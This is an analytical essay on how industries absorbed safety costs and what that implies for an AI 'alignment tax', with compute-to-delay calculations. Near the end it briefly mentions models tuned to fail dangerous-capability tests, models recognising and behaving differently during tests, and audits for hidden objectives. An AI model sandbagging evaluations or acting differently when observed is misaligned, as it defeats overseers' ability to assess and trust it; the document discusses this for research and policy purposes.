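A company has less reason to evade a safety cost if it can pass most of that cost on to customers. How much it can pass on depends on how many competitors face the same cost and on what else customers could buy.

### How much of a cost reaches customers

Suppose 50 small firms together sell 1,000 heaters a week at $100 each. Customers buy two fewer heaters a week for every $1 the price rises, and the firms together make eight fewer for every $1 they lose per heater. A rule then adds $20 to the cost of each heater.

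The new price is $116. Customers pay $16 more per heater and firms keep $4 less, which reduces both purchases and production by 32 heaters. Pass-through is therefore $16 of the $20, or 80 percent. If customers could easily switch to electric heaters and bought eight fewer for every $1 increase, the price would rise only to $110, and pass-through would be 50 percent. If the rule applied to just one of the 50 firms, that firm would still have to charge about $100 and would bear almost the whole $20.

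Oil refining is a good test of this theory. Between 2008 and 2015, the fracking boom made crude oil much cheaper for some American refineries but not for others that sold the same fuels. Muehlegger and Sweeney (2017), in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, used confidential data on every American refiner's costs and prices. When one firm's costs changed by $1, its price changed by about 5 cents. Its price changed by 22 cents when all domestic refiners' costs changed by $1, and by roughly the full dollar when foreign refiners' costs changed too.

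They then used similar estimates to predict the effect of a carbon tax that would cost refineries an average of $1.43 a barrel.

| Who pays the tax | Price increase per barrel | Share of the tax |
|---|---|---|
| One refinery | $0.08 | 6% |
| The refinery and its regional competitors | $0.38 | 27% |
| All American refineries | $0.46 | 32% |
| All American refineries and importers | $1.37 | 96% |

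A refinery that paid the tax alone would lose $1.35 a barrel, almost half the industry's average margin of $2.98 in 2004–2009. If importers paid too, 45 percent of refiners could raise their prices by more than their own tax, because their competitors emit more carbon and would pay more. Some firms may therefore gain from a rule that costs the industry money.

Pass-through estimates for other industries are also fairly high. *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing* (Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker, 2020) found that consumers paid 70 percent of changes in energy costs in the industries studied. *Pass‐through in a concentrated industry* (Miller, Osborne and Sheu, 2017) found that when costs rose across the whole cement market, prices rose by more than costs did.

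All three studies measured the cost of fuel or crude oil, which rises with every unit a firm makes. Air bags similarly add a cost to every car, but a clinical trial is a one-off cost. It doesn't make each additional pill more expensive to produce, so competition could push the price too low for the company to recover what it spent on the trial.

### How three industries recovered their costs

Carmakers had the simplest arrangement because every new car had to meet the same standards, so no rival could undercut them by leaving out air bags. But the official cost estimates don't show how much of the cost buyers paid.

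Most American electric utilities were monopolies when they built their reactors, and state commissions set their prices. A commission let a utility charge enough to cover its operating costs, recover its investment over time and earn a return on it. If the allowed return was 10 percent and the NRC required a $200 million change to a plant, customers would pay $20 million a year on top of repaying the $200 million. A utility that could raise the money at 8 percent would profit from the change.

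A commission could refuse to let a utility recover imprudent spending from its customers. Spending was imprudent if a reasonable manager wouldn't have approved it given what was known at the time. By one count, commissions made significant use of this test in 42 cases between 1974 and 1983, compared with nine in the previous 30 years.

In the largest refusal up to then, New York's commission barred the owner of the Shoreham reactor on Long Island from charging customers for $1.35 billion of the plant's expected $4.2 billion cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Barred From Billing Public for Plant* (1985). The commission blamed mismanagement, including poor planning, low productivity and a failure to cooperate with the NRC, rather than the safety rules.

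In 1989 the Supreme Court left states free to decide how to divide the cost of troubled or abandoned reactors between utilities and customers. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that a ruling for the utilities could have made customers pay the full cost. Utilities had already stopped ordering reactors by then, and the risk of not being repaid gave them another reason not to order more.

Drug companies recover the cost of trials mainly through patents, which keep cheaper copies off the market. A patent lasts 20 years from the date of application, but much of that time passes before the company can sell the drug. If a company applies at the start of laboratory testing and development takes the average times that Sertkaya and colleagues estimated, the FDA approves the drug just under ten years later, which leaves a little over ten years of protection.

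A 1984 law gives some of the lost time back. The company can claim half the time it spent on human trials and all of the review time, up to five years, but the patent can't run for more than 14 years after approval. In this example, the company would get the full 14 years. For five years after approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA also generally won't accept an application for a generic copy.

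Patients, insurers and governments pay for this protection through higher prices. The amount they pay isn't closely linked to what a company spent on safety, since a very successful drug can earn back the cost of its trials many times over and a failed one earns back none of it.

### Who can stop what

Even a company that can raise its prices to cover safety work would earn more by raising them and skipping the work. Officials can prevent this at different stages in different industries.

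| Arrangement | Example | What officials can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Medicines | The first sale | Officials rely on the company's own trial data |
| Self-certification with recalls | American cars | Further sales, once they find a defect | The public may be exposed first |
| Resident inspectors | American reactors | Operation at any time | Inspectors see only part of the work |
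| Delegation to the manufacturer's staff | American aircraft | Certification | The staff doing the checks work for the company |

The last arrangement saves the regulator money and uses the manufacturer's expertise, but it failed to prevent the problems with Boeing's 737 MAX.

Agencies can also fine companies. The maximum fines below come from the Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). They haven't risen in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented officials from collecting the inflation data, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

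| Agency | Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Breaking a safety requirement | $27,874 each, up to $139.4 million for a related series |
| NHTSA | Filing false or misleading reports | $6,823 each, up to $1.4 million for a series |
| FAA | Most violations by a large company | $75,000 each |
| FAA | Knowingly withholding safety-critical information about a design | $1.2 million |
| NRC | Any violation | $372,240 a day |

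Actual fines vary widely. General Motors paid $35 million in 2014, the most NHTSA could then impose, for its delay in recalling cars with faulty ignition switches. The NRC fined the owner of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio $5.45 million in 2005, after acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid, but NRC fines are usually well under $1 million.

Losing permission to operate is often worse than a fine. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $960,000 in revenue each day it is shut down, over twice the NRC's maximum daily fine for one violation.

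A company that considers only money will compare what it saves by cheating with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a carmaker saves $100 on each of 5 million cars, or $500 million, by using a substandard part. NHTSA's maximum fine of $139 million wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught. A recall that cost $300 a car would raise the total penalty to about $1.64 billion. Cheating would then be profitable only if the chance of getting caught was below about 30 percent.

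### Liability, insurance and INPO

Injured people and insurers also enforce safety. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to prevent injuries even where no rule applies, and an insurer can refuse to cover a dangerous plant or charge more to cover it. But a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

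Nuclear liability is unusual because American reactor owners partly insure each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each site must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every owner in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The law limits total liability to about $16 billion, which protects owners from the full cost of the worst accidents.

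Nuclear plant owners also share a political risk, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes INPO as a surprisingly successful case of self-regulation.

INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to examine each plant, and gives the plant a private rating. Chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the results, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An executive whose plant did badly therefore has to face other executives whose businesses could be ruined by an accident there.

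If a utility ignores the findings of an inspection by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), INPO can take the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO had never suspended a member as of its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Suspension would make it harder for a utility to get insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer can read the inspection reports.

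This pressure didn't always work by itself. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left. INPO's inspections also failed to prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

Performance across the industry improved greatly. In the early 1980s, the typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91 percent, and most had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses and accidents among workers had fallen by a factor of seven. These figures come from INPO itself, and NRC rules and better management probably explain some of the improvement.

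Much of this safety work also paid for itself. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026) quotes an INPO executive's estimate that even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's 2007 budget was $81.6 million, or less than $800,000 per reactor, so preventing one shutdown could cover several years of a reactor's share. INPO is therefore weaker evidence that companies will police each other when safety only costs them money. Most utilities also didn't compete for customers when they founded INPO, which made it easier to share information.

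Outsiders can't easily check INPO's work, because members must keep its reports confidential. Devanney, a reactor designer who criticizes the industry's costs, argues that the big utilities control INPO and that nothing makes it weigh safety against cost. He would benefit from cheaper rules for new reactors, but his point about cost is reasonable, because an organization created to prevent accidents gets little credit for cheap electricity.

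Newer companies have been slower to participate in INPO. As of April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a government program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers, Camacho reports. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture.

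### Takata's false test data

The Japanese company Takata made air bag inflators, which fill the bag with gas in a crash. They used ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity and then burn too fast. The metal casing can burst and throw fragments at the driver.

From 2000 to 2015, Takata gave carmakers false test data that made its airbag inflators look better than they were, according to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. Senior executives learned of the fraud years before it ended, but the company disciplined nobody until 2015, the department found.

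Carmakers relied on Takata's data when they certified their cars, and a crash test of a new car wouldn't have revealed a defect that took years to develop. The first clear warnings came when inflators ruptured on the road. Honda began a small recall in 2008, but the fraud became public only after deaths led to investigations and Honda reviewed Takata's internal records. In November 2015 Honda announced that Takata appeared to have manipulated test data.

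NHTSA fined Takata $70 million that month, with another $130 million due if it broke the settlement. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The court ordered it to pay a $25 million fine, $125 million to injured people and $850 million to carmakers. The law allowed a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. But Takata couldn't have paid anything close to the full cost of the damage, and it filed for bankruptcy that June.

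Carmakers have had to recall about 67 million Takata air bags in the United States alone, according to NHTSA. By September 2024 the agency had confirmed 28 American deaths, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The $1 billion the court ordered is about $15 per air bag recalled in the United States, far less than the cost of replacing one. The penalties helped destroy the company, but only after it had sold defective inflators for 15 years.

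### Conditions for a lasting safety cost

The table lists conditions found in at least some industries where safety costs lasted. Nobody has tested the whole list, and having most of these conditions doesn't guarantee that an industry will keep growing. Reactor owners had common rules, inspectors at every plant and a way to charge customers, but they still stopped ordering reactors.

| Condition | Shown or inferred? |
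|---|---|
| Competitors bear the same cost | Shown for prices in oil refining |
| Customers have no cheap alternative | Shown for reactors, where utilities could build coal plants instead |
| Requirements don't change during construction | Shown for reactors, where changes forced builders to redo work |
| Officials can stop a sale or an operation | Partly shown by ship inspections in ports; inferred for the five industries |
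| Officials must justify a repeal | Shown in one case, when the Supreme Court overturned the repeal of the passive-restraint rule |
| Companies can recover one-off costs | Inferred from utility rates and drug patents |
| Costs rise slowly and with notice | Inferred from car standards |
| Cheating is likely to cost more than it saves | Inferred; Takata is an example of what can happen otherwise |
| One company's accident harms its rivals | Inferred from INPO |

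## Converting industrial safety costs into an alignment tax

Most of the safety costs that lasted while an industry kept growing were small. The table lists the estimates for all five industries, each with its own denominator.

| Industry | Estimated cost | Share of what | Due to rules? | Who paid | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | About 6% | Price of a new car | Yes, voluntary equipment excluded | Probably buyers, but nobody measured the share | Yes, and it grew for 50 years |
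| Nuclear power | 30% to 300% | Cost of building the same plant without the rules | Partly, and the share is disputed | Mostly electricity customers, partly shareholders | The rules did, but new orders stopped |
| Medicines | About 20–50%, plus years of waiting | Cost of developing a drug (3–5% of sales) | Partly, since companies would run some trials anyway | Patients, insurers and governments | Yes, since 1962, with faster reviews |
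| Aviation | 0.1–0.2%, for a few rules only | Airlines' revenue | Yes | Airlines, passengers and taxpayers | Mostly |
| Chemical plants | 0.14–0.30%, forecast for OSHA's standard | Industry sales | Yes | Unclear | The core rules did, but later additions didn't |

Safety rules added a modest amount to the cost of each car, and mostly added a little to the cost of running airlines and chemical plants. They multiplied the capital cost of nuclear reactors, which builders had to pay before they sold any electricity. Drug companies had to pay for trials, which also delayed their drugs by years.

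Alignment can burden AI developers in similar ways. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post written soon after ChatGPT's release, separates lost performance, development costs and added time before release. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, similarly distinguishes competing on performance, cost and date.

### From extra compute to lost time

Training a large model resembles building a reactor, because most of the spending comes before the first sale. Suppose safety work adds 10 percent to the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. A developer that does this work has to wait until its compute has grown by 10 percent before it can match a rival that doesn't. If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the delay *t* in years satisfies *g*^*t* = 1 + tax, so:

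*t* = ln(1 + tax) / ln(*g*)

Epoch AI, a research organization, reports in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026, last updated November 5) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With *g* = 5, a 10 percent tax is equivalent to 0.095 / 1.609 = 0.059 years of growth, or about three weeks. A tax that doubles the compute needed is equivalent to about five months of growth, and one that quadruples it to about ten.

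| Extra training compute | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 4 | *g* = 5 | *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 weeks | 3.6 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| 30% (lowest reactor estimate) | 3.4 months | 2.3 months | 2.0 months | 1.8 months |
| 100% | 9.1 months | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 300% (highest reactor estimate) | 18.2 months | 12.0 months | 10.3 months | 9.3 months |

Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 for *g*. Using either end of that range doesn't change the answers much, but a slowdown in growth would. Part of the growth came from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach a practical limit of about nine months per run around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, *g* would fall from 5 to about 3.6, and a doubling would mean a delay of six and a half months.

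The column for 2.5 uses the yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, but Epoch AI points out that the top developers may hold a much larger share of that supply within a few years. Their growth would then depend more on total production. The same tax causes a longer delay when compute grows slowly.

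The formula makes strong assumptions, above all that only compute matters, not better algorithms or data, and that rivals face no such tax. It also assumes that safety work adds nothing to capability and that the tax applies to all the compute behind a model. But final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute, according to a newsletter headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the final run were a fifth of the total, adding 10 percent to it would add only 2 percent to the whole.

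If a rule reserves a share of compute for safety, the tax is that share divided by the share left for capability. Reserving 20 percent, the share in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, makes the tax 25 percent and the delay about seven weeks. Reserving a third, the share recommended by Bengio and colleagues, makes the tax 50 percent and the delay three months. Neither the pledge nor the recommendation would have applied to all of a developer's compute.

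For medicines, the delay is already in months, so the calculation converts time into compute. During a ten-month review, the FDA's usual target, an AI rival's training compute would grow almost fourfold. That delay is about as long as the highest estimate for reactors. If the rules account for all of phase 3 as well as the average review of 16 months, the delay is three and a half years, and the rival's compute would grow 280-fold. But a developer waiting for permission to release one model could still train the next, so it would lose sales for those years but perhaps not much capability.

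### The lead over open-weight models

A developer that bears an alignment tax alone risks letting its closest competitors catch up. Some of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, including by removing the safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If safety work delayed a developer by longer than that, its product would be no better than one its customers could download. With *g* = 5, four months corresponds to a training tax of 71 percent. The limit for a single developer is probably lower, since other closed models may be less than four months behind.

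The four-month figure is also imprecise. The average gap was also 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, which would take about seven months to close at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The lag was about seven months on a furniture-assembly test that requires interpreting photographs. A seven-month lead would leave room for a tax of about 156 percent.

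Coordination makes this benchmark less important. If a rule also binds the developers of open-weight models, everyone is delayed by the same amount and the order stays the same. Doubling the training compute for every model would then delay progress by five months, but no developer need lose customers as a result. The size of the alignment tax would instead be limited by how long governments and the public are willing to wait. A rule that bound only the closed developers would keep them from losing ground to each other, but their lead over open-weight models would still limit the tax they could bear as a group.

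### Costs that recur with every answer

If a safety measure doubles the compute a model needs for each answer, the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model, much as a carmaker pays for air bags in every car. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and $3 billion a year to run it for two years. Doubling the training cost would raise the total by 14 percent, from $7 billion to $8 billion, while doubling the running cost would raise it by 86 percent, to $13 billion.

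Waiting also offsets running costs more slowly than training costs. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have delivered 49 percent more performance per dollar each year since 2023. At that rate, cheaper chips take 1.7 years to offset a doubled running cost, while growth in training compute offsets a doubled training cost in five months. More efficient software would shorten the wait for running costs. Cheaper chips alone would offset a 6 percent premium, like the one on cars, in less than two months.

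*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* proposes expressing lost performance as a running cost too. If an aligned model is worse at a task than an unaligned one, the tax is the extra compute it needs per answer to match the unaligned model. If it has to generate two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. The post puts the tax for generating four answers on a tenth of tasks at 40 percent, but the figure should be 30 percent, because only the three extra answers count under the post's own definition.

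The post argues that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through an online interface can easily switch providers. Every carmaker had to pay the 6 percent for cars, so that figure is evidence of the cost an industry can sustain under a binding rule, but weak evidence of what one firm could charge on its own.

### What safety training has cost so far

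Published measurements mostly concern lost accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" cause. It cites Lin and colleagues, who found that training a model on human ratings reduced its ability to translate, understand texts and answer general questions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, on two safety datasets and found that better safety came with a larger loss of ability. The survey adds that methods for reducing the tax have still left a slight loss.

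*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that "inevitably" is too strong. It tested a small reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on three safety datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model safer but worse at reasoning. Fine-tuning on a refined version of the data preserved its reasoning ability, with similar or better safety. In a separate experiment, training on more of the ordinary safety data moved the model further from its original behaviour and reduced its reasoning ability. So some of the tax may come from training on text unlike the model's own rather than from safety itself.

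*SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) measures the alignment tax as any drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. Its method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples and trains on them with rewards that a program can check. The definition doesn't count the resources used for this extra training, so the tax is zero if performance stays the same or improves.

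*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, concludes that the trade-off between safety and usefulness depends on how researchers train and test the model. It recommends measuring both together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. That seems right, but to convert a change in a benchmark score into months, someone would still have to measure how much extra compute restores the lost performance.

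Rough older figures exist for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* guesses that developing it cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. Most of that spending didn't depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of a larger model's cost. The delay was a bigger burden than the expense. If all the spending had been on training compute, the formula would give a delay of 11 days to six weeks, but the alignment work took about nine months, and later about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

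Customers also liked the result, and in OpenAI's tests people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which amounts to a negative tax. However, most of this evidence comes from making models follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. We can learn little from it about aligning a system whose work humans can't reliably judge, and the same post predicts that current techniques will stop working at some point.

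### A tax that changes with capability

Even an accurate figure for today's models might not apply to later ones. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt treats the required tax as a function of the technology's capability. Some problems are nearly solved once someone finds the answer. Error-correcting codes, for example, permanently fix the problem of noisy signals with a small loss of efficiency. Other problems are ongoing, like computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings.

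He measures capability and safety by the total investment in each, so a 10 percent tax means spending a tenth as much on safety as on capability. The required tax starts low because a weak technology isn't very dangerous. It probably peaks while researchers are still learning how to make the technology safe, then settles at a long-run level that covers only routine precautions. There could also be several peaks, or none above the long-run level.

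Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the peak matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and the long-run level. If the conversion formula held over his whole range, from 0.1 percent of capability spending to 1,000 times that spending, the delay would range from five hours to more than four years.

A sudden peak in the tax is difficult to absorb. Suppose the required tax jumps from 10 percent to 300 percent when models reach some dangerous level of skill. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year needs nearly ten months of growth to cover the increase. Until then, it can't safely train anything more capable than it already has. A gradual rise to the same level over five years would slow the developer down without stopping it. Car standards never imposed a jump like this, but the reactor rules of the 1970s came much closer.

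The required tax also depends on how much risk people accept. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk, and the curves are far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is. In that case, a 50 percent tax might leave very little risk or a great deal.

### Reserving expensive systems for risky tasks

In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, Ozzie Gooen proposes reserving expensive safety measures for the riskiest tasks. This depends on keeping those tasks a small share of the total. If a fraction *f* of tasks goes to a system that costs *m* times as much, the total cost rises by *f* × (*m* − 1). For a system that costs 100 times as much, using it for one task in 1,000 raises the total cost by 9.9 percent, while using it for one in 100 raises it by 99 percent.

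The extra money could pay for more checking of each action, or for a model that its makers had vetted more heavily. Gooen also imagines a rule allowing only approved systems to carry out certain steps in AI development. Similarly, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calculates that if alignment research by AI systems would normally cost 1 percent of a new model's development, a 1,000 percent tax would raise that to only 11 percent.

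The weak point is identifying the risky tasks. Suppose 1,000 tasks in every million are dangerous, and the safer system again costs 100 times as much.

| How well the developer sorts tasks | Tasks sent to the safer system | Dangerous tasks missed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches 90%, with false alarms on 0.1% of safe tasks | 1,899 | 100 | 19% |
| Catches 90%, with false alarms on 2% of safe tasks | 20,880 | 100 | 207% |

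A 2 percent false alarm rate triples the total cost here, though it would be respectable in many other settings. A tenth of the dangerous tasks still get no protection.

Gooen offers two ways around this. Some tasks are obviously critical, such as training a frontier model or migrating a large company's database. Developers can also design their processes so that dangerous steps happen in only a few places, just as companies let only a few trusted employees use the bank account. He expects customers would choose an expensive, reliable system for many important jobs anyway. They probably would when a mistake would hurt them, but they have much less reason to pay when it would hurt someone else.

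He concedes that risk may be spread across too many tasks to isolate, though he doesn't expect this. It would be a serious problem if a harmful project consisted of thousands of steps that each looked routine, because none of them would go to the expensive system. The developer would then have a low alignment tax but get little safety from it.

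## Where the comparison with AI fails

Converting an industrial safety cost into extra compute or months of delay assumes that AI developers would respond to a rule much as carmakers and drug companies did. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives this assumption some support. Drug companies also profit from launching early, but they don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and her coauthors think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make it expensive to sell unsafe drugs. If so, AI developers have weaker incentives to be safe mainly because governments haven't yet imposed similar costs. But AI differs from the five industries in ways that could make such costs harder to impose.

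### Rules that take away what customers want

An air bag makes a car more expensive but doesn't stop it from doing anything its owner wants. A safety measure that makes an AI system less capable could remove what customers are paying for. Askell and colleagues give the example of a speed limit for self-driving cars.

Governments have imposed limits like this on human drivers. In 1974, after an oil embargo, Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, mainly to save fuel. Ten years later, a National Research Council committee estimated that each year the limit saved 2,000 to 4,000 lives and added about a billion hours of driving, or roughly 38 years for each life saved. Many drivers ignored the limit, but it lasted 21 years despite slowing almost everyone down. Congress let states raise it on rural interstates in 1987 and repealed it in 1995.

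In the early 1970s, regulators also ordered some nuclear plants to run below full power after learning that fuel pellets could shrink during use, which might make the fuel overheat in an accident. Utilities could tolerate this because a reactor at 90 percent power still earns most of its revenue, and better fuel later solved the problem. The NRC has since approved more than 160 power increases at existing plants, which together added about as much capacity as eight large reactors.

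When the FDA rejects a drug, patients can't get it at all. Few people protest, because most patients don't miss a drug they have never taken. But AIDS patients in the 1980s knew which drugs they were waiting for, and they pushed the FDA into approving drugs on weaker evidence.

So governments can take away function, at least when the loss is partial or temporary, or when the public has never had the product. A capability penalty on future models would probably be easier to sustain than the withdrawal of a model that millions of people already use. But AI differs from drugs in that a developer can still use an unreleased model internally, for example to write code for the next one, while a rejected drug is worthless to its maker.

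How customers react to a safety measure depends largely on which capabilities it removes. Few would miss a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, but nearly all would notice if it became worse at reasoning. The price difference between the best model and one six months older would be a good measure of how much they would mind the weaker reasoning.

### Leads that compound

An AI developer that launches a model a year early might build its next one much faster, if its models speed up its own research. An aircraft manufacturer gets little such benefit from launching a jet early. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this feedback would become strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power.

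In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is how much algorithms improve as research effort grows, which they put at about 1. The second is how much research effort increases when models become more capable. The third is how much capability increases when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5, using Epoch AI's capabilities index. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

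Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's best model gained 16 points on the index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, and the engineers' work is only one input to research. They conclude that the feedback isn't currently self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

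An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 10 percent in total, the last eight must have raised it by more than 17 percent each to reach a fourfold gain, and that rate would be above the threshold. This calculation relies on the same doubtful survey, so it justifies measuring the recent figure but doesn't show that developers have crossed the threshold.

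Other evidence suggests that the feedback is growing. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures come from the developers, and OpenAI's measures its use of AI rather than the benefit it gets from it.

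However, researchers may not have enough compute to test all the ideas AI produces, and the easiest improvements may run out. AI could also become much better at narrow tasks with a clear score without making the broader discoveries that further progress depends on.

Two of the paper's authors say in a note published by the AI evaluation organization METR (2026) that none of these obstacles is certain enough to rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. The philosopher Toby Ord is more sceptical of the most extreme scenario, in which growth becomes infinite in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that this can't happen unless the time needed for each round of improvement quickly approaches zero. Growth could still be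 faster than exponential.

The difference matters for coordination because it determines how far behind a short delay leaves a developer. Suppose one developer follows the same path as another, but five months behind. The table shows how many times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) the leader has. In the accelerating case, the exponential growth rate doubles every year, so growth rises from fivefold per year now to 25-fold per year in one year and 625-fold per year in two.

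| Years from now | Steady fivefold growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 3 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 2 times | 105 times |

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a large shared loss if nobody does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, and a small gain for one that cheats. If leads in AI compound, that loss and that gain would both be larger, which would weaken the last two conditions. A law that binds every company can restore them, but the penalty for cheating would have to be far larger than the fines that American agencies can impose on carmakers and reactor owners. But Askell and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a leader far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed.

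Developers could help settle the question by publishing how they divide research spending between people and compute, and how quickly their algorithms improve. A randomized trial that gave similar research teams different generations of a model would help more.

### Testing a brake and testing a model

No agreed test shows that an AI model is aligned, whereas an inspector can measure a car's stopping distance or count the relief valves in a chemical plant. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that crash tests work because engineers design them to resemble common accidents. A general-purpose model has no single task, and its developer may not know what people will use it for. Developers also update models often, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence.

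Even agreeing on what to test is difficult. Mykel Kochenderfer, who helped develop a collision avoidance system for aircraft, told Stanford HAI that aviation defines safety physically, whereas in AI the definition depends on the application. A physical definition still leaves open how safe is safe enough. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, Lala, Landwehr and Meyer criticized the goal of making self-driving cars at least as safe as human drivers, because matching human drivers would mean about 100 American deaths a day.

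Standards can take decades. American agencies began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967, but border officials didn't take all ten fingerprints from visitors at American airports until 2008. New York City twice delayed enforcing a law on bias audits for hiring software, partly because companies didn't understand what it required, and bias in hiring is much easier to measure than alignment.

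Other regulators have worked without a direct test of safety. The FDA often approves drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials show how the drugs affect patients. Aviation regulators check how developers wrote and tested flight software, since nobody can test it for a billion hours. Guha and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could similarly check whether a company has rigorous internal controls and follows them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose safety documentation for frontier AI based on liability rules in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

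These methods depend on experience that AI regulators don't have. Decades of flights have shown that careful software development prevents crashes, but nobody knows which development practices reliably produce an aligned model. Guha and colleagues warn that a developer could also adjust a model to fail a test for dangerous capabilities that it still has. Unlike a brake, a model may also recognize a test and behave differently during it.

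The FDA's record with AI is encouraging but limited. The agency had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and it has begun letting manufacturers get some future updates approved in advance. But each device has a defined medical purpose, so the agency knows what to measure.

Researchers can test an alignment audit by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking auditors to find it. In Samuel Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams succeeded. The fourth could use the model but couldn't examine its internal workings or training data, which suggests that inspectors would need much more access than ordinary customers have. If auditors repeatedly found goals that developed by accident in frontier models, and rarely raised false alarms, this difference from other industries would matter much less.

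### Moving models and moving chips

Moving a factory abroad takes years, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can send it to another country within hours. Askell and colleagues also note that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a strict national rule might lead governments to compete for them by offering laxer rules.

But large models need large clusters of chips, which are much harder to move or hide. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity. Guha and colleagues explain that governments already focus export controls on hardware because software is so hard to track.

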